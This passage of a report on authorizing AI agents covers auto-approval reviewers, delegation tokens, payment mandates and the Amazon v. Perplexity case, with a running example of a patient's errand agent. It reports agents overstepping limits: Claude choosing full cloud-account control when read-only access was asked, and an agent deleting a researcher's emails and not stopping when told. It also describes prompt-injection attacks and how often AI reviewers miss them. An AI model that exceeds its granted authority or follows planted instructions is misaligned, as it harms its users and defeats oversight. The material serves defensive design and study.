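Under ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting, routine steps go ahead without confirmation, but riskier ones may need it. OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, changing or deleting files, altering security settings, making purchases, and sharing health or identity information may need more review because they can affect other services, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. ChatGPT may also refuse a risky action without giving the user the chance to approve it. Claude's browser extension bars purchases and permanent deletion in every mode, so it could find Maria a new appointment, but she would have to pay the fee herself.

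Fixed categories like these are easy to understand, but they fit individual cases poorly. For example, deleting a duplicate photo and deleting the only copy of a contract fall into the same category. So the companies also use AI reviewers to examine each action in context.

Claude Code doesn't review actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits within the user's project. The reviewer checks everything else. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. If it still blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex's reviewer works similarly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it replaces the person who answers requests but doesn't expand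 what the agent can do without asking.

Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the request. A tired person could easily have approved it, because the role did include the billing access the employee wanted.

In an early test, the same reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was arguably a step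 backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), helps explain these mistakes. They gave 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files, to Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese programming agent Qwen Code. The requests were deliberately vague about whose files the agent could delete. The agents' reviewers approved most actions that went beyond the permitted targets. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the actions within the limits.

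In 132 of the 143 cases, the reviewer had no way of knowing the limit, because it appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Calling these approvals errors is therefore a little harsh. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limit, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by a user named Alex in one part of one project. On the same 132 actions, the three reviewers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the limits stated, none tried to exceed them. Switching to a more powerful reviewer didn't reliably help.

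This is strong evidence for stating the scope of a grant, and the principle applies beyond programming. If Maria says "cancel the old appointments", her agent might cancel her son's too, and a reviewer would have no reason to object. "Cancel only my own appointments" gives the agent and the reviewer a limit to check against. But Yang and colleagues could write complete and correct limits because they already knew the answers, while Maria would have to anticipate that the agent might cancel her son's appointments.

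Grading actions by risk can also undermine the limits a user states. Codex's reviewer rates how far the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the harm small or reversible. That may be sensible when the action affects a spare file, but it is less so when a patient has told her agent to leave something alone.

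Referring risky actions to the user doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A second group in Yan's study had an AI reviewer that allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, but users approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, a web page or email contains text that an agent can mistake for an instruction from its user. An email that appears to come from Maria's clinic might include a line telling her agent to send her drug list to another address. A permission prompt protects her only if she reads the address. If she has already approved a plan to "reply to the clinic's emails", that approval might seem to cover sending the list.

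Anthropic scans incoming content for hidden text that could mislead the agent, and warns the agent when it finds any. The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the incoming content, so hidden text that misleads the agent can't reach the reviewer directly. The agent's explanations are also withheld so that they can't influence the reviewer's decision.

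That protection makes ordinary review harder. Yang and colleagues found that, even with the limits stated, reviewing models missed 60% of cases in which an agent tried to cancel a computing job outside its limits. The command contained only the job's number, and the job's owner appeared in the results of an earlier search. When the researchers included those results, the models missed only 4%. Similarly, a reviewer that sees "cancel appointment 4471" needs the portal page to tell whether the appointment is Maria's or her son's, but that page could contain hidden instructions, a risk Yang and colleagues did not test.

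Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a reviewer helps more when a model is more vulnerable. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the AI reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

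A fixed set of tests can understate how often a determined attacker succeeds. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past Anthropic's reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

### Predicting what the user would say

Wu and colleagues tried to answer prompts by learning from a person's past choices. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools. For each item, participants could share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse always. The researchers then built a model that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people.

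The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no history for a user, and answers from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model answered only if it was confident. The paper doesn't make clear whether the model was confident about roughly three quarters of the decisions or only one quarter. The difference matters because the user would still have to answer the rest.

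People chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. Health and fitness came second, at 48.9%, which is surprisingly high for such sensitive data. That group included a fitness tracker and a hospital booking service, and people may be used to giving information to both.

The main weakness of this approach is that a model trained on people's choices also learns their mistakes. The researchers included some data that the tools did not need. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A model that copied those decisions would score well on accuracy while giving away data for no benefit. It could also help an attacker, since a malicious tool would only need to request something the user usually shares.

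Accuracy also weights every error equally, so wrongly sharing a film preference counts the same as wrongly sharing an HIV result. At 85.1%, about three decisions in 20 are wrong. The participants made their choices in imagined scenarios about data, so the results don't show whether a model could predict which payments or messages someone would approve.

### Turning wishes into fixed rules

Users could also settle permission questions in advance. An instruction typed into a chat isn't enough, because the agent may not follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A rule enforced by separate software would have stopped the deletions.

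A third group in Yan's study wrote such rules. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The results were:

| | Prompt for every action | AI reviewer, then user | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
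| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical correction, their results still differed significantly from those of people who answered every prompt, but not from those of the group with an AI reviewer. Yan assigned some later participants directly to the rules group, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than if assignment had been fully random.

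The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and, when prompted, approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt they had already been careful, though Yan did not collect their reasons.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were broad. A rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. The assistant never needed to read private information in the simulation, so a "never" rule for that category would not have interfered with the task, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". When they wrote the rule, they couldn't have known what the assistant would need, and most people setting up an agent will be equally unsure.

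Narrower rules might help. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm, such as one that allows messages to one recipient but still requires approval for new recipients. Similarly, ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set bounds. Maria could allow payments of up to $40 to her clinic and still get a prompt for anything larger.

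The user's words also have to be turned into a rule that software can apply. For this, Yan built a separate program in which an AI model sorted tools into categories by reading their descriptions. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in it. The model also classified five of ten difficult tools inconsistently across runs. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which would be another way to hide instructions.

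*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's written instruction, such as "the agent may see my calendar for July", into a draft of a formal permission, which she can review or change. Her review should catch obvious mistakes if she reads the draft more carefully than people read permission prompts. Permissions can also overlap. If she has given the agent access to October and separately to the whole autumn, removing either permission may leave October accessible through the other, and she has to find the overlap herself.

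Even a good rule is usually stored in the agent's own software, where the clinic can't see it. When Maria's agent asks to cancel an appointment, the clinic can't check that she allowed it unless the request includes proof.

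## Credentials that state what an agent may do

A clinic could check an agent's authority for itself if every request included signed proof of who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes supplying that proof through the technology that already lets people log in to one website with an account from another.

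### Three linked tokens

The proposal extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to data that another service holds, without sharing a password. For example, an online calendar can use it to read someone's bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login. A company such as Google, called an OpenID provider, checks who the user is and issues a signed identity token that other websites accept.

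A digital signature is a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the signed text.

South and colleagues keep the user's identity token as it is and add two more:

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider | Information about the user, as in an ordinary login |
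| Agent-ID token | The OpenID provider | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and known limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the agent's powers, and when and how they end |

Before the errand, Maria logs in to her OpenID provider, registers her agent there and signs the delegation token. The agent's maker could handle the registration in the background. The delegation token includes a hash, or short fingerprint calculated from the contents, of each of the other tokens. This prevents anyone from attaching Maria's permission to a different agent. The clinic checks the signatures and fingerprints, then compares the agent's request with the powers Maria granted.

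A simplified token for her errand, with an invented field for the spending limit, might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "maria-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "errand-agent-07" },
  "aud": "clinic.example",
  "scope": "appointment.move prescription.request bill.pay",
  "spending_limit": "40.00 USD",
  "exp": "7 December 2026, 20:00"
}
```

The "sub" field (for subject) identifies Maria, and "act" (for actor) identifies the agent. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation calls for naming both. The "aud" field (for audience) names the only service that should accept the token. If the agent tries to pay $42, the clinic's software refuses, even if a misleading web page led it to try.

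The agent's own token can prevent a different kind of mistake. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The patient's record includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the agent's diagnosis. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

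The clinic can enforce only limits that its software can process. The token above has no field for "Move the appointment but keep the same doctor." South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as a folder or a database, and prefer to rely mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. They leave standard definitions for common tasks to future research. Until those exist, each clinic could define "appointment.move" differently, and a token that permits only a time change at one clinic might let Maria's agent change the doctor at another.

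How much the agent's name reveals also depends on how the agent was registered. South describes a method, used with a popular standard for connecting agents to other software, that lets any program register without being linked to a real developer. A clinic relying on this method could recognize a returning program, but it wouldn't know whom to hold accountable.

### Asking the principal on her own device

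Suppose the clinic's bill is $55, which the token doesn't cover, and Maria has closed her laptop. The agent can still ask for her approval through Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an existing OpenID standard. The agent sends its request to the server that issues its tokens, and the server prompts Maria on her phone to approve or refuse.

Meanwhile, the agent can continue working on the prescription. It gets her answer in one of three ways: it checks with the server periodically ("poll"), the server notifies it that a decision is ready to collect ("ping"), or the server sends the decision directly ("push").

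An agent can get approval from someone other than the person who set the task. In one of South's examples, a company's agent spends several weeks enrolling a new employee. If the signing bonus exceeds company policy, the agent can request approval from whoever has the authority to give it and continue with the other steps.

CIBA offers better protection than a prompt inside the agent's own window, because Maria's answer goes from her phone to the server and a misled agent can't answer for her. This advantage disappears if the agent can also operate her phone. The agent also supplies the message that explains the request, so it could describe a payment to a stranger as a clinic bill. It would be safer for the server to take the payee and amount from the payment itself. CIBA doesn't prevent consent fatigue if agents use it for every small step.

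### When one agent hires another

Maria's agent might pass the booking to a specialist agent, which needs authority to move one appointment but not to make payments for her. Engineers use the term "attenuation" for passing on only part of an agent's authority in this way.

OAuth handles delegation to agents awkwardly. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out that a token's contents are fixed once a server has issued it, and that a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. They propose a live map of who has delegated what to whom, which a service checks at each request. The map can include conditions that change, such as whether an agent is still inside the company's network.

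Maria's agent could instead ask the issuing server for a narrower token each time it hires a helper. According to South, this keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but adds a delay at every step. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, avoid the delay by letting an agent narrow its own token without contacting anyone.

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC. It takes a secret key and a piece of text and produces a fixed-length string. The calculation is easy for anyone who has the key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. The clinic starts with a secret key K and builds a chain:

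```
S0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
S1 = HMAC(S0, condition 1)
S2 = HMAC(S1, condition 2)
```

Each new signature is HMAC(previous signature, added condition), with the previous signature as the key. A macaroon contains the identifier, the list of conditions and only the latest signature.

Say the clinic adds condition 1, "before 8 pm today", and gives Maria's agent the macaroon with signature S1. Her agent adds condition 2, "move appointments only", calculates S2 and passes the result to the booking agent, keeping S1 to itself. When the booking agent makes a request, the clinic starts from K and recalculates the chain using the conditions it has received:

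| What the booking agent sends | What the clinic calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions 1 and 2, with S2 | S2 | Match: the agent may move appointments until 8 pm |
| Conditions 1 and 2 plus a new condition 3, with S3 | S3 | Match: the agent has one more limit |
| Condition 1 alone, with S2 | S1 | No match: the clinic refuses |

The booking agent can produce S3 because it holds S2, which is the key for the next step. To remove condition 2 it would need S1, and it can't recover S1 from S2. Adding a condition such as "payments allowed" wouldn't let it make payments, because the clinic requires a request to satisfy every condition on the list, including "move appointments only".

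This guarantee has limits. Maria's agent still holds S1 and could pass it on by mistake. Anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it, unless one of the conditions ties it to a particular agent's key. Helpers can also exceed a spending limit together. If Maria's agent gives two helpers a macaroon that allows payments up to $40, they could spend $80 between them unless the clinic keeps a running total. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that track budgets and past actions for this purpose.

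Someone also has to choose the right conditions. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems let an AI model select the scope for each helper. If the model chooses a scope that is too broad, the signatures will protect it just as they would a suitable one.

### Why revocation is hard

The clinic can check a signed token without contacting Maria or her provider. This makes the check fast, but the clinic may not find out if she changes her mind.

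Consider a token that lasts 60 minutes and an agent that makes 20 calls a minute, where a call is a single request to the clinic's system. Maria revokes the token at minute 5, but the clinic doesn't hear about it. The agent can keep going for another 55 minutes and make 1,100 more calls. Several safeguards would reduce that number:

| Safeguard | Calls still possible after minute 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
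| Tokens last 10 minutes, and the server refuses to renew a revoked one | 100 |
| The clinic hears of the revocation one minute later | 20 |
| The token allows 30 uses in total | 0, because the agent used all 30 in the first 90 seconds |

Of these, only the cap on uses, which South suggests, limits the total regardless of when Maria acts or whether anyone tells the clinic. But the clinic has to keep count, and if several services accept the same token, they need a shared count or the agent gets 30 uses at each. A cap also has to suit the job. Thirty calls are probably plenty for Maria's errand but too few for an agent that manages hundreds of advertisements. Payments need a limit on money as well, because a single call can move a large sum.

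Chains of agents make revocation harder. A clinic can cancel a macaroon and every narrower copy by refusing their common identifier, if it knows to do so. If the helpers hold tokens for several services, each service has to learn that it should refuse its tokens. South calls this part of the problem largely unsolved.

Cancelling one branch of a chain may not stop an agent further down it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes a single link but lets an agent keep working while it has another valid source of authority. If Maria's errand agent and her calendar agent had both delegated work to the same booking agent, revoking the errand agent's authority would leave the booking agent working for the calendar agent. This is logical, but Maria might reasonably believe she had stopped the booking agent.

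The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives services a common way to notify each other of security events almost immediately. A related protocol lets an OpenID provider command a website directly to end a user's session. In October 2025, South treated consistent adoption as a goal that a working group on company logins was still pursuing. Workplaces will probably benefit well before patients, because an employer can insist that its software suppliers accept these signals, while Maria can't insist on this with her clinic, pharmacy and bank.

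Even a successful revocation may leave the agent's registration in place. South warns that a compromised agent could remain a dormant threat until every connected system has deleted the agent's identity. No signal can retrieve what the agent has already read, and biobank participants who withdraw face the same limit.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have taken this approach furthest. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorized. In the original design, an intent mandate recorded the user's request, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate went with the payment.

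The current version, set out in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, replaces the intent and cart mandates with a different pair. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it covers a specific purchase:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | Acceptable items and merchants | The exact basket |
| Payment Mandate, for the payment companies | Acceptable amounts, payees and cards | The exact amount, payee and card |

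If Maria is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to pay while she is at work, the agent drafts open mandates that name the clinic, set a $40 maximum and expire that evening. She sees these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, and approves them, for example with her fingerprint. When the clinic later sends a signed bill, the agent signs closed mandates for it with its own key, which the open mandates specify. The clinic and the payment companies then check the signatures and compare the purchase with her limits.

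The separation protects some of Maria's privacy, because the payment companies don't need to see what she bought and the merchant doesn't need to see her card details. A hash of the bill appears in both closed mandates, so an investigator can match them if she disputes the payment.

AP2 can also express a standing permission. Maria could allow one payment a month to her clinic, up to 12 payments and $480 in total. If a payment company doesn't recognise one of her limits, it must treat that limit as violated and refuse the payment.

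The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. This assumption is realistic, and it explains why the limits matter more than the agent's good behaviour. An agent tricked into choosing bad shoes can still buy them, but it can't pay more than the price its user set.

The protection against reusing a mandate is weaker. A misled agent with a mandate for one pair of shoes under $100 could try to buy a pair from each of two shops. AP2 requires the agent's conventional software to prevent this, but lets payment companies choose whether to reject overlapping purchases. Requiring them to do so would better fit the assumption that agents can't be trusted.

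Another weakness is that the user does not always sign for herself. In one version, Maria approves the limits with a credential on her phone, supplied by an outside body such as her card issuer. In the other, the company that runs the agent shows her the limits and signs on her behalf. The second version is simpler to set up, but merchants have to trust each agent company to ask its users properly. If Maria later says she never agreed, the main evidence against her will be a signature the company made.

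### Rival schemes and who bears the loss

The card networks have their own schemes. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard presented its Agent Pay system at a retail conference in January 2026. The system uses substitute card numbers to record what agents buy. Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT by June, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*.

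Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent, with Google's help, as a standard record of what a user approved. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the passkeys that replace passwords, announced that it would build common standards from Verifiable Intent and AP2. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how companies communicate a user's permission, while Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for it. However, AP2's mandates are also signed evidence for use in disputes, so the two overlap. Merging them would spare merchants from supporting both.

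None of this settles who pays when an agent makes a mistake. An earlier version of AP2 included an illustrative table of liability. As quoted by Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it aimed to place losses on the user, merchant or card issuer, and on the agent only if a decisive choice by the agent proved wrong. The current version provides evidence for disputes but leaves the process for resolving them to others. The mandates would probably point in these directions:

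| What went wrong | What the mandates would show | Who would look responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $60 against a $40 limit | The payment broke a signed limit | Whoever should have checked the limit and didn't |
| The agent paid the clinic $40 for Maria's son's bill, and her mandate named no particular bill | The payment was within her limits | Probably Maria, unless the clinic refunds her |
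| The agent's company signed without asking Maria | A valid signature | The company, if she can prove it |
| The clinic took the fee and never provided the appointment | What the clinic agreed to provide | The clinic |

Mandates are therefore most useful when an agent exceeds its authority. They are less useful to Maria when the agent uses its authority badly, and the signed record could even count against her. Bad decisions within the limits may be the more common mistake, since the checks should stop most payments that break a limit. Card network rules and the law decide who bears the loss, and a mandate only provides better evidence for that decision.

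### Deployment and standards by December 2026

Lumar, a company that tests websites, reports on its page *AP2* that AP2 was still in early pilots in late July 2026 and that its adoption was flat. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) concludes that payments show the approach can work but don't show that anyone has solved the problem. He doesn't know whether the approach will transfer to benefits, health, housing or complaints. His doubt seems justified, because a payment has an amount and a payee, so a computer can easily check it against a limit, whereas a request for a repeat prescription depends on facts about the patient's health.

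Outside payments, most of the work is on paper. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has several drafts:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to apply OAuth and existing identity standards for software to agents, without inventing a new protocol. The authors work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta.
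- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine extensions to OAuth so that a request can include evidence of the user's consent and pass through several agents.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want audit records to connect what the user intended, what the user delegated and what the agent did. Existing logs often show only isolated events.

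The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced the most. By September, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which may still change a great deal.

Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November. It came up in the groups responsible for OAuth and for software identity, and in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do. One discussion was about what an OAuth client identifier refers to, because engineers have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the identifier were "ChatGPT", Maria's clinic would know which product sent the request, but not which of millions of simultaneous sessions sent it, or whether a helper agent did.

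Governments are at an earlier stage. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses. An official presented the institute's next steps at a conference on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

### What a signature proves

AP2's documentation describes mandates as "non-repudiable" proof of intent, meaning that the signer can't plausibly deny them later. But a signature shows only that someone used Maria's key to approve a particular text, not that she read or understood it. In Indianapolis, some of the 16 patients who blocked every doctor may have thought they were granting access, and a digital signature on the form would not have corrected that mistake.

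The agent also drafts the mandate. If it misunderstands Maria, or a hidden instruction misleads it, the screen may show a limit of $400 when she meant $40, and she has to notice the extra zero. A payee and an amount are easier to check than a computer command, but people in Yan's study approved many unrequested actions even when the prompts were in plain words. Approved mandates will probably contain mistakes too.

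Signed limits are still useful, because a $40 mandate caps Maria's loss whether or not she read it carefully. But this objection does mean that banks and merchants shouldn't treat her signature as conclusive proof that she wanted the result.

### Agents that expose their users

A service needs to know whom an agent works for to hold it accountable, and that can reveal a lot about the agent's user. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. That instruction reveals much more about her than a record of visits to airline websites would.

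South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, to help websites direct the agent to the right place. In Flanagan's example, the airline might learn about the interview from that summary. South and colleagues also acknowledge that an OpenID provider handles every login and could build a profile of everything a person's agents do.

A provider can give Maria a different pseudonym at each service, so that her pharmacy and her bank can't easily compare records. Verifiable credentials, an alternative to OpenID tokens, let her reveal only the facts a service needs, and may not require a central provider for each login. AP2 mandates work similarly. If Maria has approved ten shops, the agent shows each shop only the part of the mandate that concerns it. South and colleagues warn that these measures add complexity, and that verifiable credentials need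 more work before they handle tasks such as revocation as well as OpenID does.

Pseudonyms also reduce accountability somewhat, because they make it harder to trace an agent that misbehaves at several services. But Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A shoe shop needs to know that someone authorized the payment but has little reason to know it was Maria, while her clinic needs her name and already has it. Standards that required every agent to identify its user everywhere would reduce privacy for little benefit.

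### Agents that carry no credential

An agent can avoid the whole system by clicking through a website as a person would. It may run in Maria's browser, where she is already logged in. Loosemore explains that the service then receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from Maria herself.

Some agents that run on a company's own computers can identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under discussion at the IETF, lets an agent's operator sign each request to a website. South compares it to a passport. The clinic can learn from the signature which company runs the agent, but not whether Maria sent it or what she allowed it to do. Web Bot Auth also works only for operators that choose to use it.

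Agent companies may have reasons not to identify their agents. South notes that websites increasingly block automated visitors, so a well-behaved agent risks being shut out along with the malicious ones. Flanagan adds that websites have a commercial motive to treat agents badly, because an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest option bypasses advertisements and offers to upgrade. If agents that identify themselves get worse treatment than disguised ones, companies will have an incentive to disguise them. Clinics that want agents to use credentials will have to make that route at least as useful as the login page, which hospital portals failed to do for relatives.

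Loosemore advises organisations to put safeguards on the action itself, since these work whether a person or an agent is acting. A service can cap what an account may spend, ask for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, send a receipt and provide a way to undo mistakes. The confirmation has to reach Maria through a channel the agent can't access. If the clinic emails her a code and the agent can read her inbox, the agent can approve its own request.

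## Amazon v. Perplexity and the law of acting for another

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can shop using a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025. The dispute is over whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to enter the customer's account when the website's owner forbids it. An appeals court ruled for Perplexity in August 2026 without answering that question.

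### How the dispute began

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet browser in its store in August 2025. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon warned Perplexity and then blocked Comet's "digital fingerprint" (the technical traits by which a website recognises a browser), but Perplexity released an update that evaded the block.

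On 31 October Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify Comet's agents openly, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. Once Comet's agents identify themselves, Amazon can easily block them, and the last demand would require Perplexity to accept the block.

Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and a similar California law. *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the complaint likened Perplexity to an intruder. Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising from a competitor.

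### The rulings

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon's letter and by sending private user data to its own servers. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

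Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges imagined a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out because he needs both the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building. By this reasoning, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers' permission to enter their Amazon accounts.

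At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that Comet could be described the same way, with the user "giving the key to Perplexity", and that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy (Stockopedia's report). On 4 August he and two other judges chose a different analogy. Their opinion, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), notes that the anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and that "whoever" covers people and companies. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't "access" anything in the law's sense. The customer is the one who accesses Amazon, using the tool on her own computer.

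The judges also noted that the act is a criminal law and that courts should resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could lead to the prosecution of ordinary people who use agents. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* summarises a brief in which civil liberties groups had argued that Amazon's view would also threaten journalists and researchers, who often study platforms with tools that volunteers let into their accounts.

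The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court focused on who accessed Amazon, not on whether Perplexity had authorization. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a company that enters a site itself, and whether a company does so may depend on how its agent is built. An assistant that works in Maria's browser on her laptop resembles Comet. An agent that operates a browser on its maker's computers, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, is closer to *Power Ventures*. Maria gives the same permission in both cases, and her clinic faces similar risks, so it would be strange for the law to treat them differently. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thinks the results will be inconsistent.

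The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. They said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore try to close the account of a customer who uses Comet or sue her for breach of contract, although it has obvious reasons not to sue its customers. So the ruling protects Perplexity better than it protects Comet's users.

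On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If the evidence shows that those servers connected to Amazon directly, Perplexity will look more like Power Ventures. As of early December 2026, the amended complaint was the latest reported step.

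Amazon has also kept blocking agents. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Even if an agent's developer wins under the anti-hacking law, the website doesn't have to let the agent in.

### Actual and apparent authority

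If the customers had sent human assistants, the older law of agency would also have applied. A legal agency relationship arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a case-law summary that American courts often follow, distinguishes two kinds of authority.

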